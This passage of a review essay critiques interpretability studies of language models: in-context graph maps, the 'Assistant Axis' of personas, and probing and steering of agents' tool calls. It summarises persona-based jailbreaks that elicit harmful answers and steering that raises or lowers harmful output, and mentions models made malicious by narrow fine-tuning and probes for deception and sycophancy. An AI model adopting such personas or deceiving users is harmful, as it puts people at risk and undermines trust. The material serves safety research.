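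Arditi acknowledges several gaps. The calculation adds the previous vector unchanged, whereas a real head first multiplies it by a matrix that keeps only a few directions. The model also has many heads and layers, while the calculation has one mixing step. The grid appears late in the text, although previous-token heads work from the start. Longer averaging cannot explain this delay in Park and colleagues' data, because their window stays at 50 tokens. Copying is also enough to solve this task, so the result may not carry over to tasks where it isn't. In the conference abstract of his post, Arditi claims only that the reorganisation "may be a byproduct".

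### Repeated mixing across layers

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) analyses what happens when the mixing continues through many layers. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, activations converge in two ways. As the text grows longer, all occurrences of a word approach one vector that doesn't depend on position. From layer to layer, these vectors mix with those of their neighbours, which suppresses patterns that vary quickly across the graph and leaves those that vary slowly. On the ring above, five rounds of mixing instead of one would raise the share of the top two components from 37 to 75 per cent.

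This explains details that the energy hypothesis did not. The energy falls because the fast patterns fade, and it stays above zero because the slow patterns persist or even grow. Yang and colleagues therefore regard the falling energy as a result of the process, not its cause. The edges of the grid look squashed in the PCA plot because attention gives more weight to words that occur more often, and a random walk visits the edges less often than the centre.

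The theory assumes that each word attends to a mixture of earlier copies of itself, its neighbours, all words, and the first token. By Yang and colleagues' count, these four types cover more than 70 per cent of the attention in real models. The theory's attention to neighbours resembles that of induction heads, which read from many earlier positions. But Arditi's grid remained after the removal of the top 32 induction heads, so the theory may describe the arithmetic correctly but attribute it to the wrong heads.

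Yang and colleagues also predicted that the model would tolerate errors. They made 1 per cent of the steps jump to a random word, and in long texts the model's predictions eventually contained almost no invalid steps. A copier that chose the most frequent successor of each word would pass this test too.

### Moving and deleting the map

To test whether the grid directions affect the output, Park and colleagues changed the last word's activation along the first two components to match the average for another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57 per cent of cases, against 16 per cent after a random change. With three components the figure was 68 per cent. They describe this as a partial causal role. But the shift also makes the activation resemble that of the other word, and a copying circuit that receives it could look up that word's successors,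 so the test doesn't show that the model uses positions on a map.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism*, collected the top two components from ten walks on the same arrangement of words, found three dimensions that covered most of them, and removed those three from the residual stream. Average accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7. Removing the 32 most important copying heads reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the three dimensions as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to chance. The subspace matters for the task, which counts against calling the grid a mere by-product. But previous-token heads write to this subspace, and induction heads may need what they write, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from damage to the copying itself.

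Ransome's comparison of the subspaces bears more directly on modularity. Different walks gave very similar subspaces when each word kept its place on the grid, but the subspaces barely overlapped when he shuffled the words. A reusable part for representing grid positions should use much the same directions whichever word is in each position. Neighbour mixing predicts the change, because after the shuffle each word's vector includes different neighbours.

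### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish copying from inference by mixing two graphs in one text. They alternated 100-token segments from a grid and a ring, and in one version both graphs used the same 16 words. When each graph supplied half of the segments, PCA showed both graphs, in what the researchers describe as orthogonal subspaces. They argue that a copying circuit would have blended the two graphs into one picture.

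This argument is weaker than it sounds because principal components are always perpendicular, so two graphs that appear in different components are automatically in orthogonal subspaces. Neighbour mixing could also produce both graphs, since each word's average would contain some of its grid neighbours and some of its ring neighbours. The slowly varying patterns of the two graphs differ, and PCA can assign them to different components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave measuring how well the subspaces align with each graph to later work. In their test of the ring, the normalised Dirichlet energy, which is lower when neighbours are closer, rose slightly from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew longer.

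They also found that the model needed more text to follow the grid than the ring, and interpreted this as a preference for simpler structures. But the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16, so each pair of neighboring words appears less often in a grid walk of the same length. A model that only copied pairs from earlier in the text might therefore also need more text for the grid.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues ran causal tests with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. They prepared 200 pairs of texts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended on the same word. They saved the last token's residual stream during the grid text and inserted it at the same layer during the ring text. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a full switch to the grid's predictions, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer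 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The value at layer 30 is unsurprising because the last token's residual stream already contains most of the prediction that close to the output.

To test for copying, they separately examined grid neighbours that never appeared next to the final word in the ring text. Patching at layers 26 and 30 favoured these neighbours too. But the inserted activation came from a grid text of 1,400 tokens, in which each ordered pair would have appeared about 29 times. The model could have copied the answer while processing that text, and the patch would then have transferred it.

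For steering, they subtracted the average activation in ring texts from the average in grid texts, and added five times this difference to new ring texts. This moved the predictions 45 per cent of the way towards the grid. Subtracting the difference moved them the other way. A random direction of the same length had an effect of only 2 per cent, and a direction computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels had almost none, so the effect probably depended on the direction of the change and not only on its size. The residual stream therefore contains a signal that distinguishes the two kinds of text and affects the output, but a signal with two values carries much less information than a map of 16 words. Steering was also poor at raising the scores of particular neighbours that were absent from the text.

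Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the graph in parallel. Their results are consistent with this but don't rule out other explanations, and they have not yet ablated individual heads in the layers where patching worked.

### Using the grid for another task

If the model had a map of the grid, it should be able to use the map for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the user's message contained the walk and asked for the next word. The models reliably gave valid words in the first condition but struggled in the second, although their activations matched the graph equally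 well in both. An induction circuit would explain the difference, because in the second condition formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the answer, so the token before the answer is no longer a word whose successors the circuit can look up.

In a harder task, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it, and then asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 by 4 grid, the models answered about 40 per cent of the questions correctly. Guessing a neighbour seen in the walk would score 33 per cent when the rule was a single step. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The activations of the same words also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

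Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert", meaning they can be read from the activations but play no causal role in the new task. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Some structures learned from a prompt do play a causal role. In *Context Is King* (2026), activation patching on a different task indicates that the model uses a map of relations that exists only in its prompt.

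## Role personas and the Assistant Axis

The grid in Llama's activations came from averages over 16 words, and averages over characters produce a larger map of the same kind. A chatbot can answer as a pirate, a judge or a ghost, but by default it answers as a helpful AI assistant, the character its developers trained it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters, or personas, in the activations of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found that a few directions account for most of the differences between personas, and that the leading direction measures how close a model is to its default character.

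### From 275 roles to a few components

Lu and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to list 275 roles, from engineer and tutor to oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) for each role, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each prompt with each question gave 1,200 responses per role.

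Another language model then judged whether each response played the role fully, showed traits of the role while still identifying as an AI, or did not play the role at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses that did not play the role. For each role, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all tokens of the remaining responses, treating full and partial role-play separately, so one role could yield two vectors. They then subtracted the mean of all the vectors and ran PCA.

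| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance | Same, for random noise | Components for 70%, traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | about 256 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | about 267 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | about 231 | 7 |

*Measured values from Lu and colleagues. The next subsection explains the calculation for noise.*

The first component runs from characters such as bard, ghost and trickster to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default Assistant's average activation lies 3 per cent of the component's range from the evaluator end, but nearer the middle on the next nine components. Later components agree less across models. The second runs from collective beings such as swarms to individuals in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in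 Gemma.

The way the researchers sorted the responses probably strengthened the first component. Gemma's 448 vectors came from 275 roles, so at least 173 roles contributed both a full and a partial vector. The judge separated the two kinds by whether the model still called itself an AI, so the sorting added variation in how closely the vectors resembled the Assistant.

A second run of the experiment avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues replaced the roles with 240 character traits. They computed each trait's vector by subtracting the average activation under prompts that discouraged the trait from the average under prompts that encouraged it. The first component again had traits expected of an assistant at one end (calm, methodical, conscientious) and traits that developers discourage at the other (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

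### How many components noise would need

After centring, 275 role averages span at most 274 dimensions, and Gemma's 448 vectors span at most 447. Gemma's 4 components should therefore be compared with what PCA would return for 448 vectors with no structure, rather than with the 4,608 coordinates of an activation.

Isotropic noise, which has no preferred direction, provides that comparison. Its variance spreads almost evenly over the components, as it did for the random word vectors before mixing. If it were perfectly even, 70 per cent of the variance would take 70 per cent of the components, or 192 of 274. But chance makes some components larger than others. For $n$ random vectors with $d$ coordinates, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the eigenvalues. Relative to their average, they lie between

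$$(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n-1}{d}$$

For Gemma, $\gamma$ is 0.097, so the eigenvalues range from 0.47 to 1.72 times the average. The 256 largest components, about 57 per cent of all components, are needed to reach 70 per cent of the variance. With one vector per role, the number would be about 165.

All three models beat this baseline easily, but the result says little about how a network is organised. Suppose the centred vectors have equal length, and let $\theta_{ij}$ be the angle between vectors $i$ and $j$. The participation ratio is then

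$$PR = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}\cos^2\theta_{ij}}$$

or one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs, counting each vector's pair with itself. For 448 noise vectors the ratio is about 408. A ratio of 4 means only that the average squared cosine is 0.25, as it would be if every pair had a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5. To find fewer dimensions than in noise is to find that the vectors are correlated.

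We should expect correlation between roles, since a bard and a ghost both answer in ornate prose, and a reviewer and a consultant both write reports. A table of how often each role used each word would probably show strong correlations too, even though such a table has no modules. Lu and colleagues report no noise or shuffled baseline for their component counts. They do compare results across three models, across roles and traits, before and after a model's training as an assistant, and between two ways of computing the axis. These comparisons show that the pattern is repeatable, but not whether it comes from the network or from the text.

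### What the averages leave out

Averaging a role's responses removes most of the variation within that role. If the responses vary independently, averaging 1,200 of them divides the variance by 1,200. If the variance of single responses is nine times as large within roles as between them, differences between roles account for 10 per cent of the variance among single responses but more than 99 per cent of the variance among the averages. The researchers also subtract the overall mean, which removes whatever the shared questions add to every role's activations.

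The components therefore describe differences between average characters, not the model's activity as a whole. Lu and colleagues projected 18,777 responses from ordinary chats onto the persona components, which explained between 19.4 and 33.6 per cent of the variance. They suggest that the rest concerns the content and syntax of the responses.

The list of roles also affects which component comes first. If a fraction $p$ of the roles lies at distance $D$ from the others along some direction, the variance along that direction is $p(1-p)D^2$. If 10 per cent of the roles are nonhuman characters, this is $0.09D^2$. If 50 per cent are, it is $0.25D^2$, nearly three times as much, although the network is the same.

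Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, illustrate how much the choice matters. They applied the method to small, hand-picked lists of characters in Llama 3.2-3B. One list had eight deceptive characters such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones such as a whistleblower, and the default assistant. Another had flatterers and critics. In each case, the first component matched the contrast the researchers had built into the list, separating deceptive from honest characters in the first and flatterers from critics in the second.

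Such components can still be useful. Mahadik and Skapars trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to activations, to detect deception and sycophancy. Probes using only the first three persona components usually worked better on unfamiliar datasets than probes using the full activations. For a combined list, they also tested random subspaces and principal components of the datasets themselves, the kind of baselines that the component counts lack. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether these correspond to distinct persona states or result from how they built the axis.

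### One direction or several

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly than by the first component, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully role-playing vectors. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. However, the two are not always closely aligned. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not place the default Assistant at one end.

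Any two groups of activations with different averages define such a direction, so the claim that one exists is weak. Finding the same direction under different conditions is more interesting. Lu and colleagues fed the responses of the assistant version of Gemma to its base model, which was trained only to predict text. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those from the assistant version. They infer that the axes were probably present before Gemma was trained as an assistant. But both versions processed the same text, so the similarity may only reflect differences in style within that text.

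Changing the language is a harder test. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. In English, this smaller set closely recovered the original axis, with a similarity of 0.964. Across the other 30 languages, similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

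Measurement error does not explain the low values. Two independent extractions of the axis had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the two languages shared one true axis and the extractions differed only by random error, the English and Swahili axes should have a similarity of about $\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}$, or 0.93. The measured value is far below that, so the axes differ, but they still overlap, because the value is far above the absolute cosine of about 0.01 that is typical for two random directions in Qwen's 5,120 dimensions.

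Similarity to English rose with a language's share of the web pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive (rank correlation 0.774). The trend held when Yoo and colleagues included responses that failed the role-play filter. Differences in how finely the model splits each language into tokens explained part of the trend, but not all of it. Chinese is an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621 despite its large share of the web. The translations remain a weakness because no human checked them, and poor translations would probably be most common in the languages with the lowest similarity.

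If a reusable part of the model represents the Assistant, it should use much the same directions in every language. By that standard, Qwen has at best a common core with additions for each language. Yoo and colleagues found signs of such a core when they looked for the words that each language's axis makes the model more likely to produce. The top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages.

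### Steering the persona

There is stronger evidence that the direction influences output. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger and economist, and asked the models questions such as "What is your name?" while steering them along the axis. Without steering, Qwen identified itself as a language model. Steered away from the Assistant, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. Under the strongest steering, the models often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

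Steering towards the Assistant made the models harder to misuse. The researchers tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that assigned the model a character willing to answer it. Without steering, 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of these combinations produced harmful responses, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone. Steering significantly reduced harmful responses, mostly by leading the models to give harmless answers rather than refuse.

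Steering along the axis also changed what base models wrote, although the researchers had computed the axis in the versions trained as assistants. They had the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to more completions in which the speaker was a therapist, consultant or other helpful professional, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as kinder and friendlier. Because the base models wrote this text themselves, it is better evidence than the PCA on borrowed responses that the direction influenced what the models wrote before assistant training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits associations with helpful human characters from the base model and later acquires others, such as being an AI.

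Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen in nine languages, using a well-known prompt that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. Harmful assistance fell from 51.1 to 22.9 per cent under strong steering towards the Assistant, and rose to 57.7 per cent under steering away from it. Steering away along each language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering away along the English axis. This difference is statistically reliable but small given how far the axes diverge, so the directions that the languages share may account for most of the effect.

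### Influence without a separate part

A direction can influence output without being a module. The experiment closest to a test for modularity is activation capping, which Lu and colleagues designed to keep a model in character. For an activation $h$ and an axis $v$ of length one, it applies

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along the axis and $\tau$ is a threshold. Capping moves any activation below the threshold up to it and leaves the others unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping activations at several layers reduced harmful responses to the role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence hardly changed.

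We would expect this selectivity from a module, but it is only half of a double dissociation, because no intervention in the study damages mathematics while leaving the persona intact. The selectivity is also weaker evidence than it appears, since capping may barely change the activations of a model that is already answering test questions as the Assistant. A stricter experiment would remove the whole persona subspace and compare the damage with that from removing other subspaces of equal variance.

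It is also unclear what single function the axis would correspond to. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing a demon than an angel. Distance from the Assistant makes harmful behaviour more likely, but the character also matters.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity, if any, counts as a mind when a language model talks: the model itself, a single conversation, or a persona. Personas are better candidates if they are stable and rest on identifiable structure inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin take the 4 to 19 components as a good sign of a structured persona space, arguing that one dimension would be too few to distinguish many characters and that as many dimensions as the residual stream has would mean little structure.

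The weak point in this argument is that a few hundred averages could never have spanned the residual stream, so their failure to do so is not evidence of structure. The low component counts, compared with more than 200 for the noise baseline, do show structure in the vectors, but correlated writing styles would also produce it.

The effects of single persona directions give Beckmann and Butlin better evidence. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and subtracting an "evil" direction from its activations suppresses the change. Beckmann and Butlin infer that such directions act as gateways that select among ways of responding the network has already learned. In a footnote, they suggest that personas largely share the same underlying circuitry and that the persona directions adjust how it operates. On that view,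 a few directions control the network's character, but each persona does not have its own circuitry. The directions could still be modules if their only function were to select a character, but an experimenter would have to show that removing them leaves the model's knowledge and skills intact.

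## Tool choice and multi-step agent runs

Persona directions affect the character in which a chatbot answers, but a language model can also act as an agent, working on a task over many steps and using tools such as a web search or a program that issues refunds. At any step, the model can write a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Researchers can easily check which tool a model chose, so tool choice is a convenient test of whether a few directions control a decision.

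### Tool vectors and their dimension

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how a model picks one tool from a list. They wrote two or three requests for each tool, such as a question about the weather in Tokyo for a weather tool. For each request, they recorded the last layer's residual stream at the final token of the prompt, just before the model writes a tool's name. They averaged these activations over each tool's requests to get its tool vector. With $K$ tools, the centred vectors span at most $K-1$ dimensions.

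The researchers measured the spread of the vectors by $k_{90}$, the smallest number of principal components that explain 90 per cent of the variance. For 15 tools, $k_{90}$ can be at most 14, and it was 10 or 11 in the five models for which they had full results. It is 13 for random points, because 90 per cent of 14 equal components is 12.6. With so few tools, the vectors are only a little more concentrated than random points. The gap is much wider for 200 tools from ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, where $k_{90}$ was 36 in Gemma 3 4B and 167 for random points.

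But the requests all share the same long prompt, while random points share nothing, so Wu and colleagues added a stricter baseline. They kept the prompt and its list of tools but replaced the requests with questions that need no tool, on topics such as Roman history and quantum physics.

| Model | 15 tools | 15 other topics | 200 tools | 200 other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 9 | 36 | 39 |
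| Qwen 3 4B | 10 | 8 | 80 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 9 | 72 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 7 | 84 | 11 |

*Components needed for 90 per cent of the variance, from Wu and colleagues.*

With 15 items, the tools needed more components than the other topics in every model, but with 200 the direction of the difference varied. The low dimension is therefore not specific to tools. It also varies with details of the prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, $k_{90}$ fell from 57 to 22 when the list grew from 500 to 1,000 tools, apparently because the prompt was so long. A different selection of 500 tools gave 30 instead of 57. Wu and colleagues use PCA only to describe the vectors and base their claims about tool choice on steering.

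### Switching from one tool to another

To steer a model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added a multiple of the difference between the two tool vectors, once, at the last token of the prompt:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$$

With steering at $\alpha = 0.7$, eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote the name of tool $b$ in 56 to 78 per cent of 210 ordered pairs, compared with at most 1 per cent without steering. In the three models the researchers examined most closely, random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs.

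Steering at the last layer can change only the first token of the reply, and four of the 15 tools had names beginning with "get", so it could succeed on at most 165 of the 210 pairs. The three best models switched 161 to 163. The vector could have achieved this just by raising the score of a word. Wu and colleagues checked this by removing from the steering direction everything that directly raised the score of any of the 15 names. Hardly any switches survived at the last layer, but 92 to 100 per cent survived at the middle layers where steering most outperformed simply raising the name's score. Part of the choice therefore happens before the model converts its state into words.

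The meaning of the tool vectors is less clear. A separate program that was given only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as the model's activations did, so the activations might merely reflect the topic. To test this, the researchers kept each request fixed and deleted the matching tool from the list. They then checked whether the activations from before or after the deletion better predicted which replacement the model would choose. In 21 cases at the last layer, exactly one of the two predictions was correct, and in 18 of those it was the one based on the activations after the deletion. So the activations also depend on which tools are available.

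Steering never switched between "send_email" and "send_message", whose vectors are nearly parallel. On ToolBench, it usually moved the call to the right domain, such as finance, but reached the right tool in only about a third of pairs. Tool names that share a first word explain some of these failures. Steering did switch between other similar tools in most trials, though less often the more alike they were. If each tool had its own part of the network, similar tools should still be separable, so a continuous space of meanings would produce this pattern more naturally than separate units would.

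### Calling a tool or answering directly

An agent must also decide whether to use a tool at all. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, had five models begin each part of a response with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". For each heading, they averaged the activations at its opening marker, then subtracted a tool heading's average from the "Reasoning" average. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations should make it reason instead of calling the tool, and removing the activations' component along that vector should have the opposite effect.

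Both predictions held in nearly every case. On mathematics problems, adding the vector reduced Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per question, and removing the component raised them to 2.25. On questions that need current information, removing the component raised the model's calls from 2.05 to 3.87. The exception was Mistral-Nemo on those questions, where adding the vector barely changed the number of calls (1.19 against 1.20).

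More tool use did not improve overall performance. Both interventions lowered accuracy on both kinds of question in all five models. Chen and colleagues infer that the unsteered models already strike a partial balance between using tools and answering directly. General damage from the interventions would also explain the losses, and one result supports this explanation. On tasks where the model has to ask the user for missing details, Llama-3.1-8B asked more questions after the removal, but its two scores for recovering those details fell by more than two-thirds. If the direction affected only the number of questions, removing it should not have made the questions so much less useful.

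In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated the decision more tightly by building pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb. They kept the pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool. For example, Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference in layer 24 activations over 300 pairs to get a tool-call vector. On 200 new pairs, adding the vector always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one.

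This score is perfect partly because the selected pairs excluded prompts on which the verb made no difference. A harder test used conversations from a customer-service benchmark, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the same vector suppressed 36.7 per cent of tool calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0 per cent of the turns where the model would have answered in text. A random vector of equal length suppressed 1.5 per cent of calls and induced none.

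The vector clearly affects the decision during a real run, but it could do so without there being a separate tool-calling module. Gong and colleagues found that most of the tendency to call tools comes from the template in the prompt that shows the format of a call. Neutral requests had an average call probability of 0.85. Verbs such as "discuss" reduced it to 0.004, partly by activating features that mark a tool as unnecessary. They also report that reproducing the decision faithfully requires computation spread over many components. The vector may therefore only summarise the result of that computation.

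### Links between tool calls

Later calls in a run can depend on the output of earlier ones. For example, one call may return a customer's identifier, which a later call uses to find an order. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested whether the activations contain information about these links. They ran Qwen3-32B as a shop assistant and linked an earlier call to a later one whenever at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output reappeared in the second call's arguments. Of the 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs, 286 were linked.

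They trained a linear probe on the activations at the ends of the two calls, averaged over seven layers, and tested it only on runs held out from training. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a linked pair scores higher than an unlinked one, where chance is 0.5.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 |
| Text overlap, tool names and position | 0.830 |
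| Tool names and position | 0.823 |
| Position only | 0.792 |
| Activations of an untrained copy, and position | 0.738 |
| Activations, with shuffled labels | 0.491 |

*Results from Sun and Kazakov. Position means the two calls' places in the run and the total number of calls. The last value is an average over 500 shuffles.*

The probe looks very strong compared with shuffled labels, but a baseline using only five numbers that describe the order of the calls scores 0.792. Adding the activations raises that score by 0.077, or by only 0.039 when the baseline also includes the text and tool names. Both gains are statistically reliable. On a benchmark where the model lists all its calls at once, order alone scored 0.891 for indirect links, which run through an intermediate call, and the activations added nothing.

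Sun and Kazakov also tested whether the probe follows the links or the particular values passed along them. They made small changes to fixed runs from another benchmark and replayed them. Swapping one value for another of the same type hardly affected the decoded links (0.02 standard deviations), while emptying a tool's output changed them considerably (0.70). Because the runs were fixed, the difference cannot be due to the agent changing its plan. However, emptying an output changes the text more than swapping a value does, and they did not test a value change of comparable size.

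The evidence is weakest on whether the agent uses this information. The researchers replaced the activations at one call with those from a run that differed in a single link. The probe's output at a later call shifted slightly, by 0.008, but the agent's next call never changed in either Qwen or Llama-3.3-70B.

### Predicting the outcome of later edits

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 coding-agent runs by two open-weight models on 1,231 programming tasks. After each edit to the code, they checked whether the program parsed, whether it passed its tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether any previously passing test now failed. Linear probes on the models' activations reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 at identifying programs that currently passed all their tests. No task appeared in both the training and the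 test data, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50.

The researchers then trained probes to predict the same properties several steps ahead. For the model Laguna-XS.2, the AUROC for predicting whether the program would pass all tests fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 over 25 steps on one benchmark and from about 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. Silva and colleagues conclude that coding agents anticipate their future programs up to roughly 25 steps ahead. The probes predict whether a future version will work, not which edits the agent will make.

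Even that prediction may need no anticipation. Each label stays in force until the next edit, and the median run contains only two edits in 52 steps, so the program 25 steps ahead is often the present one. Consider a probe that detects only the current label, with an AUROC of $A$. If the label is still the same after $k$ steps with probability $p$, whichever value it has then, the probe's AUROC for the future label is

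$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(2p - 1)$$

A value of $p = 0.59$ would produce the first benchmark's fall from 0.77 to 0.55, and $p = 0.73$ would produce the second's fall from 0.82 to 0.65. Neither value seems high for runs with so few edits. The activations may also reflect the task's difficulty, which affects both present and future programs. Shuffling the labels removes both their persistence and their relation to difficulty, so that control cannot rule out either explanation. A better baseline would predict the future label from the current label, the step number and an estimate of the task's difficulty. If the activations predicted the future label better than this baseline, the case for anticipation would be much stronger.

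### Agreement between repeated runs

Another approach is to repeat the same task and compare the runs. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for and read documents. They then computed the average cosine similarity between the runs' activations at the fourth step. They call high similarity "representational commitment", which they take to mean that the runs have settled on one approach.

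Questions whose runs had more similar activations varied less in run length, with a correlation of −0.35. The association was stronger in Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and on a second set of questions (−0.83). But runs that have read the same documents should have similar activations and also behave alike. A simple measure of word overlap between the retrieved texts, which gives rare words more weight, predicted the variation better than the activations did (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, the association with the activations disappeared.

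The similarity does not indicate whether a commitment is premature. It averaged 0.90 on questions that the agent answered correctly and 0.93 on questions that it consistently answered wrongly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On hard questions, the similarity was unrelated to the variation in run length.

Mehta and Datta also looked for a direction that represents commitment. They took the average activation for questions with high accuracy and subtracted the average for questions with low accuracy and variable runs. The result was almost parallel to the first principal component, which explained 53 per cent of the variance between questions. However, this component may reflect the type of question rather than commitment, because it was also nearly parallel (cosine 0.95) to the difference between easy questions, which were yes-or-no comparisons, and hard ones, which required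 several searches. Steering along a similar direction made run lengths more consistent on two of five questions and had no effect or a slightly adverse one on the others.

### Use of layers over a run

Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, studied how many layers an agent relies on as a run proceeds. They skipped one layer $s$ and measured how much the contribution $C_l$ of each later layer $l$ changed:

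$$E(s,l) = \max_p \frac{\lVert C_l - \tilde C_l \rVert}{\lVert C_l \rVert}$$

Here $\tilde C_l$ is the contribution after the skip, and the maximum is over positions $p$ in the text. In the first turn of a coding task, skipping a layer mostly affected a few other layers. By the fourth turn, the effects were larger and extended through most of the network. Cui and Luo conclude that agents use deep layers more as a task becomes more complex.

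The text also gets longer with every turn, and a maximum tends to rise with the number of values it covers. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 draws and about 3.9 for 10,000. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the size of the increase would differ, but some increase is likely even if the agent processes every token in the same way. Cui and Luo repeated the analysis on separate sets of tasks and had Qwen process runs that another model had written. The pattern recurred, but the text grows in those runs too. Comparing an early turn and a late turn padded to the same length would control for this growth.

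### Decodability and dimension

Of these experiments, only the PCA of tool vectors and of question averages measured dimension. The work on links between calls and on future programs showed that a linear probe can extract information, which is possible with any number of dimensions. If activations had 5,000 independent coordinates of equal variance, and one of them was positive when a program works and negative when it fails, a probe could read the answer perfectly even though the participation ratio would be 5,000. The steering experiments averaged many differences into a single vector, so they would have produced one direction however many the model uses. Cui and Luo measured how many layers matter, not how many directions the activations occupy.

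PCA on the activations of whole runs would measure dimension more directly, but runs contain several kinds of repetition that can make activity look low-dimensional. One is that successive states are correlated. If each value has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, and the correlation decays at that rate over longer gaps, then 50 steps estimate an average about as precisely as $50 \times 0.1/1.9 \approx 2.6$ independent observations. A probe tested on steps from the runs it was trained on can also succeed by identifying the run, so Sun and Kazakov held out whole runs.

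A recurrent reasoning model, which applies the same layers repeatedly to refine its answer, illustrates the difficulty. When such a model solves mazes, two principal components account for 88.3 per cent of the variance in its states, pooled across 300 puzzles. Successive states have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so if they are equal in length, each step moves the state by only about a tenth of that length.

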